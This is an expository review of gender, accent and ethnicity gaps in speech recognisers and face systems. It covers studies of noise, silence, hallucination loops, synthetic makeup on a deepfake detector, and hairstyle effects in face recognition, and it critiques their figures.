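Pitch is still a plausible cause of some gender gaps, because a recogniser trained on recordings with few high voices may handle them less well. Pitch depends on fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. Men and women also differ in their formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth that help to distinguish vowels.

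Fucci and colleagues tested this in 2023 by changing the training recordings. They used 504 hours of TED talks, with about 70% of the segments spoken by men. Each time a recording was used in training, software had a 50% chance of altering the voice. The software picked a male or female target at random and moved the pitch into that range, centred on 140 Hz for men and 250 Hz for women. If the target differed from the speaker's sex, it also shifted the formants. This raised the share of female voices from about 30% to about 40%.

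| Test set | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 talks | 8.51% | 7.67% | 10.79% | 10.50% |
| 12 talks | 8.72% | 8.10% | 6.59% | 6.62% |

Women's errors fell by 9.9% and 7.1% in relative terms, and men's hardly changed. The gap narrowed from 2.1 to 1.5 points in the 12 talks because women had started with the higher error rate. In the 27 talks, where men already had more errors, it widened from 2.3 to 2.8 points.

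Two further results suggest that the shortage of training data matters more than sex itself. When the software shifted each voice's pitch only within the range for the speaker's sex, women's relative improvement on the 27 talks fell from 9.9% to 0.6%. The largest gains came at unusual pitches, including 200 to 220 Hz, where the male and female ranges overlap and both sexes benefited.

Fucci and colleagues added no noise to the test recordings, so their experiment measures clean error. Pitch could also affect robustness when a perturbation removes particular frequencies. The low-pass filter in AequeVox, for instance, produced flags against women and none against men. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, cites a 2025 finding that telephone codecs, which compress speech for transmission, reduce the quality of women's speech more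 than men's. That finding concerns sound quality and does not show how many more words a recogniser gets wrong.

A more direct test would compare men and women whose voices have the same pitch. If pitch causes the robustness gap, recognition accuracy should fall about as much for high-voiced men as for women in the same range. If it still falls by different amounts, something else causes the gap.

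### Nine recognisers on clean speech

Ginjala and colleagues wanted to know whether newer recognisers, which contain a large language model, treat groups more or less equally than older ones. Language models learn mostly from standard written English, so they might "correct" other ways of speaking. The nine recognisers have three designs:

- **No language model.** Wav2Vec2 converts each short slice of sound directly into letters.
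- **A built-in language model.** Whisper has an encoder, which converts the sound into numbers, and a decoder, which writes the text piece by piece. The decoder predicts each piece from the sound and from the text it has already written. The researchers tested the small, medium and large-v3 versions.
- **A separate language model.** Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen and two versions of IBM's Granite-Speech pass the encoded sound to a language model that had already learned from text.

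The test recordings were about 16,400 clips from Common Voice and 26,500 from Fair-Speech. The table shows the WER for Black speakers, who had the highest rate with every recogniser, and four ratios on clean speech.

| Recogniser | WER, Black speakers | Ethnicity, max/min | Accent, max/min | Men / women, Fair-Speech | Women / men, Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.6% | 1.58 | 2.13 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
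| Whisper-small | 18.6% | 4.04 | 3.23 | 1.79 | 1.05 |
| Whisper-medium | 12.4% | 3.28 | 3.15 | 1.42 | 1.06 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 3.13 | 5.34 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.0% | 3.68 | 2.72 | 2.42 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 3.03 | 1.82 | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7% | 3.47 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.12 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 13.4% | 2.53 | 3.30 | 1.53 | 1.04 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 2.28 | 3.74 | 1.59 | 1.03 |

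The ethnicity ratios do not support the worry about language models. They range from 2.28 to 3.68 for the five newer recognisers and from 3.13 to 4.04 for Whisper. Each ratio's baseline is the group with the lowest WER, which is not always White speakers. For Whisper-small, the baseline is Asian speakers, whose WER is 4.6%, compared with 10.5% for White speakers. The ratio of Black to White speakers' WER for that model is only 1.8.

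From the small to the large version of Whisper, the ethnicity ratio improved from 4.04 to 3.13, but the accent ratio worsened from 3.23 to 5.34. All nine recognisers made more errors on men's speech than on women's in Fair-Speech, where a larger share of the men than of the women are Black, but errors were nearly equal for the two sexes on Common Voice.

### Noise, echo and missing sound

The researchers altered every clip in 12 ways, using four perturbations at three severities:

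- **Noise** at 20, 10 and 0 dB. At 0 dB, the noise is as powerful as the speech.
- **Echo** that takes 0.3, 0.6 or 1 second to fade by 60 dB.
- **Inserted silence**, a pause placed at a random point and lasting 25%, 50% or 75% of the clip's length.
- **Masking**, which replaces 10%, 20% or 30% of the recording with silence, in several pieces.

The researchers tested nine recognisers under 12 conditions on two datasets, for a total of 216 runs. They left out changes of pitch and speed, which Shah and colleagues had already covered, and reported amplification ratios for ethnicity and accent but not for gender.

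Masking 30% of the recording was the most damaging condition. On Fair-Speech, it raised the WER of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B from 4.7% to 33.9% and that of Whisper-small from 11.5% to 57.8%. It also lowered the ethnicity ratio for every recogniser, with amplification ratios between 0.36 and 0.79. Ginjala and colleagues describe the gaps as compressed because all groups end up with high error rates.

The ratio can fall even when masking raises every group's WER by the same amount, so its fall does not mean that masking harmed Black speakers less than others. For Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, masking added about 29 points to the average WER. If it had added exactly 29 points for every group, Black speakers' WER would have risen from 8.5% to 37.5% and that of the best-served group from 2.8% to 31.8%. The ratio would have fallen from 3.03 to 1.18, an amplification ratio of 0.39. The same calculation gives about 0.32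 for Whisper-small and 0.81 for Wav2Vec2. Equal rises would thus produce a range much like the observed one, so the result is compatible with a robustness gap of zero.

Milder conditions changed the ethnicity ratios less. Noise at 0 dB lowered the ratio for most recognisers but raised it by a factor of 1.12 for Granite-Speech-8B. The strongest echo raised it slightly for four recognisers, by factors of 1.09 to 1.13. Echo had little effect on accuracy, raising the WER of Whisper-large-v3 only from 7.8% to 8.4%.

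Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the smallest accent gap of the recognisers, but noise widened it. With noise at 10 dB, its accent ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.96, an amplification ratio of 1.63.

| Accent | Clips | Clean WER | WER with noise | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 51 | 8.0% | 11.5% | 3.5 |
| Australian | 98 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 0 |
| Canadian | 99 | 4.6% | 3.9% | −0.7 |
| England | 381 | 6.7% | 8.0% | 1.3 |
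| Indian | 511 | 7.8% | 11.3% | 3.5 |
| United States | 1,193 | 5.8% | 7.4% | 1.6 |

The ratio of 2.96 compares African speakers with Canadian speakers, who had the highest and lowest WER in noise, and is based on 150 clips. Canadian speakers' WER fell by 0.7 points in noise, probably by chance, since at about ten words per clip that is a difference of about seven words. Comparing the two largest groups, Indian and US speakers, is more reliable. Noise raised WER by 3.5 points for Indian speakers and 1.6 for US speakers, a robustness gap of 1.9 points, and the ratio between their WERs rose from 1.34 to 1.53. This suggests that the accent gap did widen, but by a factor of about 1.1 instead of 1.6.

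*Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) reports a similar result for babble, the noise of other people's voices, in systems that receive speech together with a picture of a face. With a still picture and babble at 5 dB, the WER of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.8% to 38.0% for Indian accents and from 8.2% to 24.1% for US accents. The WER of an audio-visual version of Whisper rose from 28.3% to 71.0% for Indian accents and from 14.2% to 40.4% for US accents.

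The robustness gap between Indian and US accents is 12 points for Gemini and 17 points for Whisper. As a ratio, the gap rose from 1.2 to 1.6 for Gemini but fell from 2.0 to 1.8 for Whisper. The two measures agree for Gemini, but Whisper's high error on clean audio keeps its ratio down.

### Words that nobody said

The largest change in any accent ratio came from inserting silence. A pause lasting 25% of each clip raised the accent ratio of Whisper-small from 3.23 to 15.0, an amplification ratio of 4.64. The error rate for African accents rose to 4.2 times its clean value, while the rate for Canadian accents barely changed.

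Ginjala and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which predicts each piece of text partly from the text before it. Without sound to constrain the prediction, the decoder may add words that merely fit the preceding ones, or repeat a phrase until it reaches its length limit. The researchers argue that this happens more often for some accents, because the decoder relies more on its own predictions when the sound is unfamiliar.

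Good evidence supports the first part of this explanation, that missing sound leads some decoders to add words. The researchers tested this on Fair-Speech by masking 30% of the recording and counting the inserted words.

| Recogniser | Inserted words | Share that were repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10,365 | 35% |
| Granite-Speech-8B and 2B | 10,187 and 7,689 | 49–57% |
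| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4,552 | 30% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 1,353 | 3% |

Wav2Vec2, which has no decoder of this kind, also produced almost no repetitions (under 2% of its insertions). All the recognisers transcribed the same recordings, so the differences come from the recognisers.

These tests give weaker support to the second part, that some accents trigger it more often. The African-accent group has 51 clips and about 500 words, so a rise in WER from 20% to about 85% is roughly 330 extra errors. Each Whisper transcript could run to 440 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a single clip stuck in a loop could account for most of the rise. At 50% and 75% silence, the amplification ratio fell back to about 1.1. The researchers suggest that mild silence crosses a threshold that sets off loops, but a rare loop in one or two clips would produce the same pattern.

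Whisper-large-v3's result on Indian accents raises the same doubt. On clean recordings, its inserted words amounted to 9.6% of the words spoken, against 1.5% for Whisper-medium. In one clip, it transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". But its WER of 19.0% has a 95% interval of 9.5% to 43.5%, and the lower end is close to the 9.4% that would remain without any inserted words. Resampling the 511 clips can remove nearly all the insertions only if a few clips contain most of them.

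When Ginjala and colleagues inserted 75% silence, Whisper-large-v3's error rate fell from 19.2% to 14.5% on Indian accents and rose from 7.7% to 30.4% on accents from England. They conclude that a perturbation can move a recogniser's bias from one group to another. Alternatively, loops may be rare and erratic, and the accent with the highest error rate may be whichever one they happen to occur in.

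Measuring the share of clips with a loop, instead of the number of inserted words, prevents one clip from dominating the result. Ginjala and colleagues used this measure in September 2026 when they compressed Whisper's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training, to four bits each and left the recordings unchanged. With the smallest version of Whisper, the share of looping clips rose from 1.2% to 6.3% for speakers of English with a Yoruba accent (from about 8 to 41 of 648 clips). It rose from 1.5% to 9.2% for Hausa accents and from 4.6% to 30.3% for Kanuri accents, though the Kanuri group had only 66 clips. On Fair-Speech, it rose from 0.5% to 1.3% for Black speakers. The changes for White speakers and most other groups were smaller and not statistically significant.

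These counts are better evidence that loops affect some accents more than others, though they apply to a very small recogniser running on cheap hardware. With Whisper-large-v3, the same compression did not significantly raise the share of loops for any accent.

### Audio compression and the luck of a training run

Ginjala and colleagues also suggest why some designs are fairer than others. A recogniser compresses sound into a limited number of units before passing it to a language model, and heavy compression may discard the fine details of pronunciation that distinguish accented words. Qwen3-ASR compresses the sound least, Canary-Qwen more, and Granite-Speech most. At a similar model size, their accent ratios rise in the same order (1.82, 2.00 and 3.30). The share of repetitions under masking also rises in this order. The ethnicity ratios followed a different order, with 2.53 for Granite-Speech-2B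 and 3.03 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B.

The recognisers also differ in their training data, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of the data and the decoder. They tested only English, in read or prompted speech, and applied each perturbation alone. The language models' training data may also include the Common Voice sentences, since many come from Wikipedia. The researchers argue that memorised text cannot help under heavy masking, yet the newer recognisers keep their lead there. This argument is unconvincing, because a recogniser that has memorised a sentence could use it to fill in the masked words.

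In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (September 2026), three of the same researchers, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, tested compression on its own. They trained Granite-Speech-2B further on 460 hours of audiobooks, varying only the compression, from 168 down to 63 units per ten seconds of speech, and the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples.

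One study compared three levels of compression and three random seeds, and measured the relative gap between groups on clean speech. For ethnicity on Fair-Speech, the seed explained 85% of the variation in the gap and compression 8%. For accent on Common Voice, the seed explained 91% and compression 1%. Compression explained most of the variation for gender (88%) and age (91%), but heavier compression raised the max/min ratio for one and lowered it for the other.

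Six recognisers that differed only in their seed had WERs within 0.04 points of one another on unseen audiobooks but up to 8.57 points apart on Common Voice, so the ordinary accuracy check does not reveal this variation. Using 960 hours of more varied recordings weakened the effect of the seed but did not eliminate it.

The researchers use the spread between seeds to estimate how far apart two recognisers must be before the difference exceeds chance variation in training. This threshold is 0.77 for the ethnicity max/min ratio and 3.38 for the accent ratio. By that standard, the accent ratios of 1.82 and 3.30 in the April test are too close to show that compression matters. The estimates are rough, because they come from six runs of one model, and the companies that released the April recognisers trained them on far more data. The researchers also report that, on Common Voice, only 5 of the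 36 pairs of recognisers in the April test differed by more than sampling error for accent, and none did for gender.

The gap between groups can vary by chance from one training run to another, so a researcher who claims that a design causes a smaller gap needs to test several training runs of each design. A buyer testing one finished product does not need to know how other runs would have turned out. A developer needs to repeat the test after retraining, because the gaps may change even if the average accuracy does not.

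### Noise calculated to cause errors

Unlike ordinary random noise, adversarial noise is faint noise that an attacker calculates to make a particular recogniser produce as many errors as possible, so it tests the worst case. Shah and colleagues found that it increased the errors of Whisper's large version more for women than for men in LibriSpeech. This surprised them because the method does not target any particular frequencies.

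In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) tested an older recogniser, Wav2Vec2-base, on 100 clips from each of seven accents. Parekh first found patterns in the recogniser's internal activity that distinguish one accent from another, then calculated noise that disturbs those patterns. The noise was about 60 dB below the speech, far too quiet to notice.

On clean recordings, the gap between the best- and worst-served accents was 21.3 points. Accent-targeted noise widened it to 31.8 points, raising errors by 15.6 points for Indian accents and 5.1 for US accents. Noise aimed at a random set of patterns widened the gap to 30.9 points, so most of the increase comes from calculated noise in general, which has a larger effect on accents the recogniser already handles poorly. The remaining 0.9 points are specific to accent, a small difference for a test with 700 clips.

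### Live voice models

The newest evidence concerns live voice models, which answer spoken questions aloud without a separate transcription step. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, September 2026) audits two of them, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live.

One test varied the speaker and kept the recording conditions the same. Google's speech synthesiser read the same 120 texts in 24 voices, one for each combination of two sexes, three age bands and four accents. Each text came with a comprehension question, and a program checked the model's answer against the correct one. Each voice read every text in four speaking styles, which made 11,520 trials per model.

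| Accent | gpt-realtime-2, correct answers | gemini-3.1-flash-live, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

Both models gave about 1.9 times as many wrong answers for Mandarin-accented voices as for General American ones. The largest differences between age bands were 3.2 and 2.5 points. The models were 5 to 6 points better at recognising speaking style, such as cheerful or sad, in female voices than in male ones.

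Every voice was synthetic and read the same texts, so neither vocabulary nor microphones can explain the gaps. The synthesiser might, because each accent consists of six artificial voices from one Google product, and its version of a Mandarin accent may differ from how people with that accent speak. The gap was larger for OpenAI's model than for Google's, so it is not only a quirk of how Google's models process Google's voices. Shamsaie and Modarressi also compared their synthetic recordings with 60 hours of real speech. The gaps agreed well across groups (a correlation of 0.86), but that comparison used other, openly available models, not the two live ones.

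One quality check may have made the gaps look smaller. It transcribed every synthetic recording automatically and regenerated the 3.1% whose transcripts differed from the script by more than 5%. If those recordings were mostly in strong accents, the check replaced some of the hardest recordings with easier versions.

The accent gaps are clean gaps because the audit added no noise, echo or silence to the recordings. Adding the same noise to every recording would turn the audit into a robustness test in which all groups say the same sentences at the same recording quality.

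## Adding synthetic makeup to faces

Pu and colleagues digitally added makeup to pictures of men and women and checked whether a deepfake detector could still tell real faces from fake ones. They presented the test at a workshop in May 2022 and knew of no earlier work that had used metamorphic testing to look for gender bias in such detectors.

The detector was MesoInception-4, a small neural network from 2018 that classifies one face image at a time. Pu and colleagues chose it because it is fast and its developers had reported accuracy above 95%. Deepfake detection has changed a great deal since then, so the results show what this kind of test can reveal but are weak evidence about current products.

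### The images and the makeup

The pictures came from FaceForensics, a collection of real videos and forged versions of them. The forgeries in this test used Face2Face, which transfers one person's facial expressions to another's face. Pu and colleagues cut out the faces and discarded those their software could not apply makeup to, such as faces turned to the side. They kept 3,168 images for training, 352 for validation and 1,930 for testing, with equal numbers of men and women in each set.

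Training the detector on equal numbers of images of men and women barely narrowed the gap in accuracy between them. The detector was 4.09 percentage points more accurate for women when the researchers trained it on the original, unbalanced images, and 4.00 points more accurate when they trained it on balanced ones, so the number of images of each sex does not explain the gap.

To apply makeup, a program located 68 landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the lips. It used them to mark out the areas for eyeliner, eyeshadow, blush and lipstick, filled each area with colour, then blurred the colour and blended it into the photograph. In the "adaptive" version, the program measured the skin colour between the eyebrows and adjusted the makeup to match. For light, medium and heavy makeup, the researchers instead visually sorted the faces into three skin-tone categories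 and set a fixed intensity for each.

They tested three metamorphic relations:

1. Adding makeup should not change the verdict (one test case, with adaptive makeup).
2. The intensity of the makeup should not matter (three test cases: light, medium and heavy).
3. The part of the face should not matter (three test cases, with light makeup on the eyes, cheeks or lips).

### Results for men and women

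The table shows recall (the share of fakes caught) and accuracy. The gap is women's accuracy minus men's, in percentage points.

| Makeup added | Recall, men | Recall, women | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 92.2% | 86.4% | 90.1% | 3.7 |
| Adaptive | 28.3% | 44.2% | 63.4% | 71.1% | 7.7 |
| Light | 6.5% | 24.3% | 53.2% | 61.4% | 8.3 |
| Medium | 7.8% | 28.1% | 53.9% | 63.4% | 9.5 |
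| Heavy | 21.5% | 50.7% | 59.9% | 73.7% | 13.8 |
| Light, cheeks only | 86.2% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 89.1% | 5.3 |
| Light, eyes only | 85.2% | 89.8% | 82.5% | 88.7% | 6.2 |
| Light, lips only | 10.2% | 33.4% | 54.8% | 61.9% | 7.1 |

Every test case lowered the detector's accuracy for both sexes and widened the gap between them. Lipstick alone cut recall by 80 points for men and 59 for women, nearly as much as light makeup on the whole face, while blush and eye makeup cut it by 5 points at most.

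The forgery method may explain the effect of lipstick. Transferring an expression changes the mouth a great deal, so lipstick probably covers some of the traces a detector needs. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) reports that many detectors are more likely to call a real video fake if the person barely moves their mouth. It suggests that this bias comes from FaceForensics++, the enlarged version of the same collection, where several forgery methods reduce mouth movement. MesoInception-4 processes only still images, so it cannot measure movement, but a detector trained on these forgeries may well learn to rely on the mouth.

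Heavy makeup reduced the detector's performance less than light makeup did, which is surprising if makeup itself is the problem. Pu and colleagues suggest that heavy makeup is easier for the detector to pick up, but they did not test this.

### The added errors are missed fakes

The published figures imply nearly equal numbers of real and fake images in the test. Accuracy is then the average of recall and the share of real images that the detector passes as real, which gives:

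Share of real images passed = 2 × accuracy − recall

Without added makeup, the detector correctly recognises about 83% of men's real faces (2 × 86.4 − 90.2). With adaptive makeup, this rises to about 98%. For women, it rises from 88% to 98%. All the extra errors are therefore fakes that the detector classified as real.

In a test of 100 fake and 100 real images of men, the detector would miss 10 fakes and flag 17 real images before the makeup was added, and miss 72 fakes and flag 2 real images afterwards. With light makeup, it labelled almost everything real and caught only 6.5% of the fakes, whereas random guessing would catch half. Pu and colleagues describe this result as close to random guessing because accuracy fell to about 53% for men.

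Accuracy also substantially understates the robustness gap. With adaptive makeup, the share of fakes missed rose by 62 percentage points for men and 48 for women, a gap of 14 points. The accuracy gap widened by only 4 points because false alarms fell more for men, which partly offset the missed fakes. With heavy makeup, the robustness gap in missed fakes was 27 points.

A missed fake harms the person it shows and anyone it deceives. Ju, Hu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection* that undetected deepfakes can manipulate public opinion and erode trust in detectors. A false alarm harms the person whose genuine video is labeled fake. In this test, the added harm fell on people in forged images, and more on men than on women.

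Raising a detector's threshold also makes it catch fewer fakes and flag fewer real images. Makeup may have lowered the scores of all the images, with the detector still partly able to rank fakes above real ones. A tester can check this by also reporting the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random fake gets a higher score than a random real image, which Pu and colleagues did not report.

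### Mistakes in the published account

Some numbers in the researchers' discussion do not match their results table, and the discussion understates the effect of makeup.

- **The fall in accuracy.** They write that adaptive makeup lowered accuracy by around 4% for both sexes. The table shows falls of 23 points for men and 19 for women. The accuracy gap widened by exactly 4.0 points, so they may have confused the two.
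- **The size of the gap.** They give 4.53 and 5.79 points as the accuracy gaps for light and medium makeup, where the table gives 8.3 and 9.5. Their figures are close to the increases over the original gap.
- **Heavy against adaptive makeup.** They write that accuracy was higher with heavy makeup than with adaptive makeup. This is true for women but not for men.
- **Swapped labels.** Test case 5 is eye makeup in the list of test cases and blush in the results table, and test case 6 is the reverse. Both had small effects, so little depends on which is right.
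- **Lipstick on women.** Recall of 33.4% and the reported precision of 97.6% (the share of flagged images that really were fake) imply an accuracy of about 66%, not 61.9%. The reported F1 score, which combines recall and precision, agrees with those two figures, so the accuracy is probably the error. The gap for lipstick would then be about 11.5 points instead of 7.1.

The size of the test set is also uncertain. If it had 1,930 images in total, there would be about 480 fakes of each sex. The 24.34% recall and 97.96% precision for women with light makeup cannot both come from that many fakes, but they fit 240 fakes detected out of 986, with 5 false alarms. Several other rows also fit 986 fakes, so the test may have used about 1,930 images of each sex.

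Even the larger number would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the images are video frames, and frames of the same person are not independent. Pu and colleagues give no confidence intervals and don't say whether they kept all frames of a video on the same side of the training/test split. If they didn't, they tested the detector on some of the faces it was trained on.

None of these problems could account for a fall in recall of 48 to 62 points. The difference between the sexes is less secure.

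### The same makeup, but perhaps not the same change

The software treated men's and women's faces alike, but it may not have changed them equally. Women in the training images probably wore makeup more often than men. Pu and colleagues did not count how often each did, but *Mixed-Modality Dual Face-Hair Retrieval* (2026) reports that, in two other large collections of face photos, makeup appears in about 65 to 72% of the women's pictures and under 0.3% of the men's. If FaceForensics is at all similar, the added makeup made women's faces look like others in the detector's training data, while men's faces with makeup looked like almost none of them.

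Men's recall may have fallen further because men wearing makeup were unfamiliar to the detector. That would be a weakness in the detector, but it would have more to do with unfamiliar faces than with masculinity. A tester could check this by grouping the women by whether they already wore makeup. If unfamiliarity is the cause, recall should fall more for the women who didn't.

Correlated attributes cause a similar problem in deepfake detection. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of AI Biases in Deepfake Detection*, Xu, Terhörst and colleagues labelled 47 attributes in five deepfake datasets and found strong correlations between some of them. They tested three detectors and found that some attributes raised the error rate on fakes several-fold. In such data, an apparent effect of sex may be due to makeup, beards or long hair.

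Without added makeup, the detector caught 92% of the fakes of women. If many of those women were already wearing real makeup, the drop in recall may come from how the software draws makeup rather than from makeup itself. The software paints over part of the face and blurs the edges, which could hide traces of forgery whatever the colour. A useful control would paint the lips in their own colour, with the same blurring, and see whether recall still falls.

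Pu and colleagues print sample images and say that the makeup should look natural, but they report no human ratings of how natural it looked. AequeVox's listening test had faults, but it did measure whether people could still understand the altered speech. Raters could similarly have judged whether the makeup looked real, with separate results for men and women. If it looked artificial on men but ordinary on women, the two groups did not get the same test.

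The relation itself is also open to question, because software that paints lipstick onto a face after filming manipulates the video, unlike lipstick worn during filming. A detector would arguably be right to flag real faces with digital makeup. This does not affect the main result, because MesoInception-4 flagged fewer real faces, not more, but it could affect tests of other detectors.

### Other detectors and other cosmetic changes

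*Deceptive Beauty* (Concas, La Cava and colleagues, 2025) tested two detectors on faces before and after applying a skin-smoothing filter like those in phone apps. The study trained both detectors on Celeb-DF, a collection of real and face-swapped celebrity videos, and kept each detector's threshold fixed.

| Detector | Real faces flagged, before | Real faces flagged, strongest filter | Fakes missed, before | Fakes missed, strongest filter |
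|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 22.4% | 57.0% | 22.3% | 8.0% |
| VGG19 | 30.2% | 25.0% | 30.1% | 48.4% |

The same filter on the same images made one detector flag more than twice as many real faces and made the other miss far more fakes. Cosmetic changes therefore do not always produce the pattern that Pu and colleagues found, in which detectors pass real faces and miss fakes. A tester has to report both kinds of error for each detector. Concas and colleagues did not compare men with women.

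*Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues, 2025) tests how the recall of five other detectors varies with sex, makeup and other attributes. The researchers requested faces from two image generators, StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion, covering every combination of 25 attributes, including "man" or "woman" and "no makeup", "makeup" or "heavy makeup". They compared recall between faces that differed in one attribute and matched on the rest. Each attribute had ten tests, one for each pairing of detector and generator.

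After correction for multiple comparisons, "no makeup" made a significant difference in eight of the ten tests, "heavy makeup" in six, "man" in four and "makeup" in two. Like MesoInception-4, the detectors tended to catch fewer fakes of men than of women. But the differences in recall were at most about 5 points, a small fraction of the drop that Pu and colleagues measured, possibly because the generators drew the makeup as part of the face instead of adding it to an existing forgery.

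Some of the combinations are unrealistic. The list of attributes includes a moustache, a beard or both, but no option for a face without facial hair, so the generators produced images of women and children with facial hair. The published results also average the effect of makeup over both sexes, so they do not show whether makeup widens the gap between men and women.

Lamsaf and colleagues also tested whether the detectors did better on attributes that were common in their training images. They found no strong positive correlation and concluded that the detectors' design and training method matter more than the mix of faces. That agrees with the 4-point gap that remained when Pu and colleagues balanced their training set. But the evidence is mixed, because the correlation was about 0.6 for one detector with both generators, and −0.93 and −0.81 for two others on the Stable Diffusion images.

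No published result here repeats the full experiment of Pu and colleagues on a current detector. The outcome would be hard to predict from theirs because detectors differ widely even without makeup. *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* (2025) compares 15 detectors, and its measure of the gap in false positive rate between the sexes ranges from 1.2 to 20.7.

### Makeup and hairstyle in face recognition

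Face recognition systems often make more mistakes with women than with men, and several researchers have suggested makeup as a cause. If a woman wears makeup in one photo but not in another, the two photos may look less alike, which would produce false negatives (failures to link two photos of the same person).

Using synthetic faces, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that makeup affects software that guesses a person's gender. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that one gender classifier, trained on photos of celebrities, relied mostly on the corners of the eyes, where people wear eye makeup. Both findings are about guessing gender, which is a different task from identifying a person.

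Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, tested makeup by balancing the photos instead of altering them. They used police mugshots and web photos of Asian celebrities. They first matched women's and men's photos on how much of the face was visible, because hair covers more of women's faces on average. Women's false negative rate then fell to about the men's level or slightly below it in the mugshots, but stayed higher than men's among the celebrities.

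They then labelled the photos with a makeup classifier from Microsoft and kept equal numbers with and without makeup for each sex. For each sex, this left 2,702 mugshots of White people and 7,820 photos of celebrities. Women's false negative rate fell further in both sets, though it was still higher for female celebrities than for male ones.

Makeup therefore seems to explain a small part of the gap in false negatives, and perhaps more of it among celebrities, who wear more makeup. A weakness of the method is that few men wear visible makeup, so balancing the sexes probably meant dropping most of the women who did, and those women may differ from the rest in age, hairstyle or photo quality.

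In the mugshots, women also had more false positives (matches between photos of two different people), even when the visible face was matched. Albiero and colleagues suggested that women's faces are more alike. In 2023, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues offered another explanation in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*. Two men often differ in facial hair or baldness, which makes them easier to tell apart, while two women rarely do. In the mugshots, a classifier found facial hair in 70% of the photos of White men and 90% of those of Black men.

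To test the idea, they dropped all photos of people who were bald or had facial hair. They then paired each photo of a woman with one of a man whose hair covered nearly the same part of the picture. They measured the gap between the sexes with d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average similarity scores of two groups, in units of their standard deviation. The table gives the results for ArcFace, a widely used open recognition system.

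| Photos | Different people, before | Different people, after | Same person, before | Same person, after | Photos per sex, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots, Black people | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 | 2,127 |
| Mugshots, White people | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 | 684 |
| University photos, White people | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.228 | 0.000 | 344 |

Scores for pairs of different people determine false positives, and scores for pairs of the same person determine false negatives. Balancing hairstyles but not makeup nearly removed the gap in same-person scores and shrank the gap in different-person scores by 24 to 75%.

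The balanced sets are small, so Bhatta and colleagues also drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size from the original photos. They concluded that chance was highly unlikely to explain the results because the balanced gaps lay more than one standard deviation from the average of the random subsets, but a difference of one standard deviation is weak evidence. The evidence is overwhelming for pairs of photos of different Black people, where the gap was 0.129 against a random average of 0.503 with a standard deviation of 0.019. For pairs of the same person in the university photos, the gap of 0.000 is only 1.2 standard deviations below the random average.

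The balancing also relied on an imperfect classifier. In a check, it correctly identified 32 of 100 clean-shaven Black men and 81 of 100 clean-shaven White men, so the balanced set left out many Black men who belonged in it. The photos contained little makeup, and Bhatta and colleagues caution that hairstyle may matter less, relative to other causes, in pictures of celebrities.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework*, Ozturk, Conwill and colleagues (2025) applied 125 filters from four phone apps to 3,000 photos of 500 men and 500 women, each photographed on three different days. Filters that warp the face harmed recognition most, while those that change colours had little effect. The filters from two Chinese apps, Meitu and Pitu, mostly add makeup or adjust colours. The five worst Meitu filters produced a false negative rate about one-seventieth that of the five worst Instagram filters.

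The researchers used d′ differently, as the distance between scores for the same person and scores for different people, so a higher d′ means better recognition. They compared filtered photos with originals. With Meitu filters, d′ was 9.0 to 9.4 for women and about 9.8 for men. With Pitu filters, it was 10.0 to 10.3 for women and 9.7 to 10.0 for men. The gaps between the sexes were within the spread of results across filters, so the researchers saw no major difference.

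Both sexes got the same filters, so a tester should compare men and women filter by filter rather than use the spread across filters, which measures how much filters differ from one another. With Meitu, women scored lower in all four of the researchers' groups of filters, which might be a small, consistent gap. Ozturk and colleagues do not report separate scores for men and women on the unfiltered photos, so readers cannot tell whether the filters caused that gap or it was already there.

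Their photos would suit a better test, in which the tester adds the same makeup to one of two photos of each person and reports each sex's false negative rate before and after. A newer set, *FFHQ-Makeup* (2025), has 18,000 faces in five makeup styles each, but only one original photo per face. A recognition system would therefore compare two versions of the same photo, which is much easier than matching photos from different days. The set is also poorly suited to testing deepfake detectors, because a generator produced the versions with makeup and a detector that labeled them fake would arguably be correct.

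## Adding noise, blur and poor lighting to faces

Security cameras, doorbells and phones often produce images that are noisy, blurred or poorly lit. Dooley and colleagues altered photographs of real people in these ways and checked whether software still found the face. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, altered synthetic faces and checked whether software still recognised the person. Both studies found larger effects on some groups than on others, but their results for men and women conflict.

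### Fifteen corruptions and six face detectors

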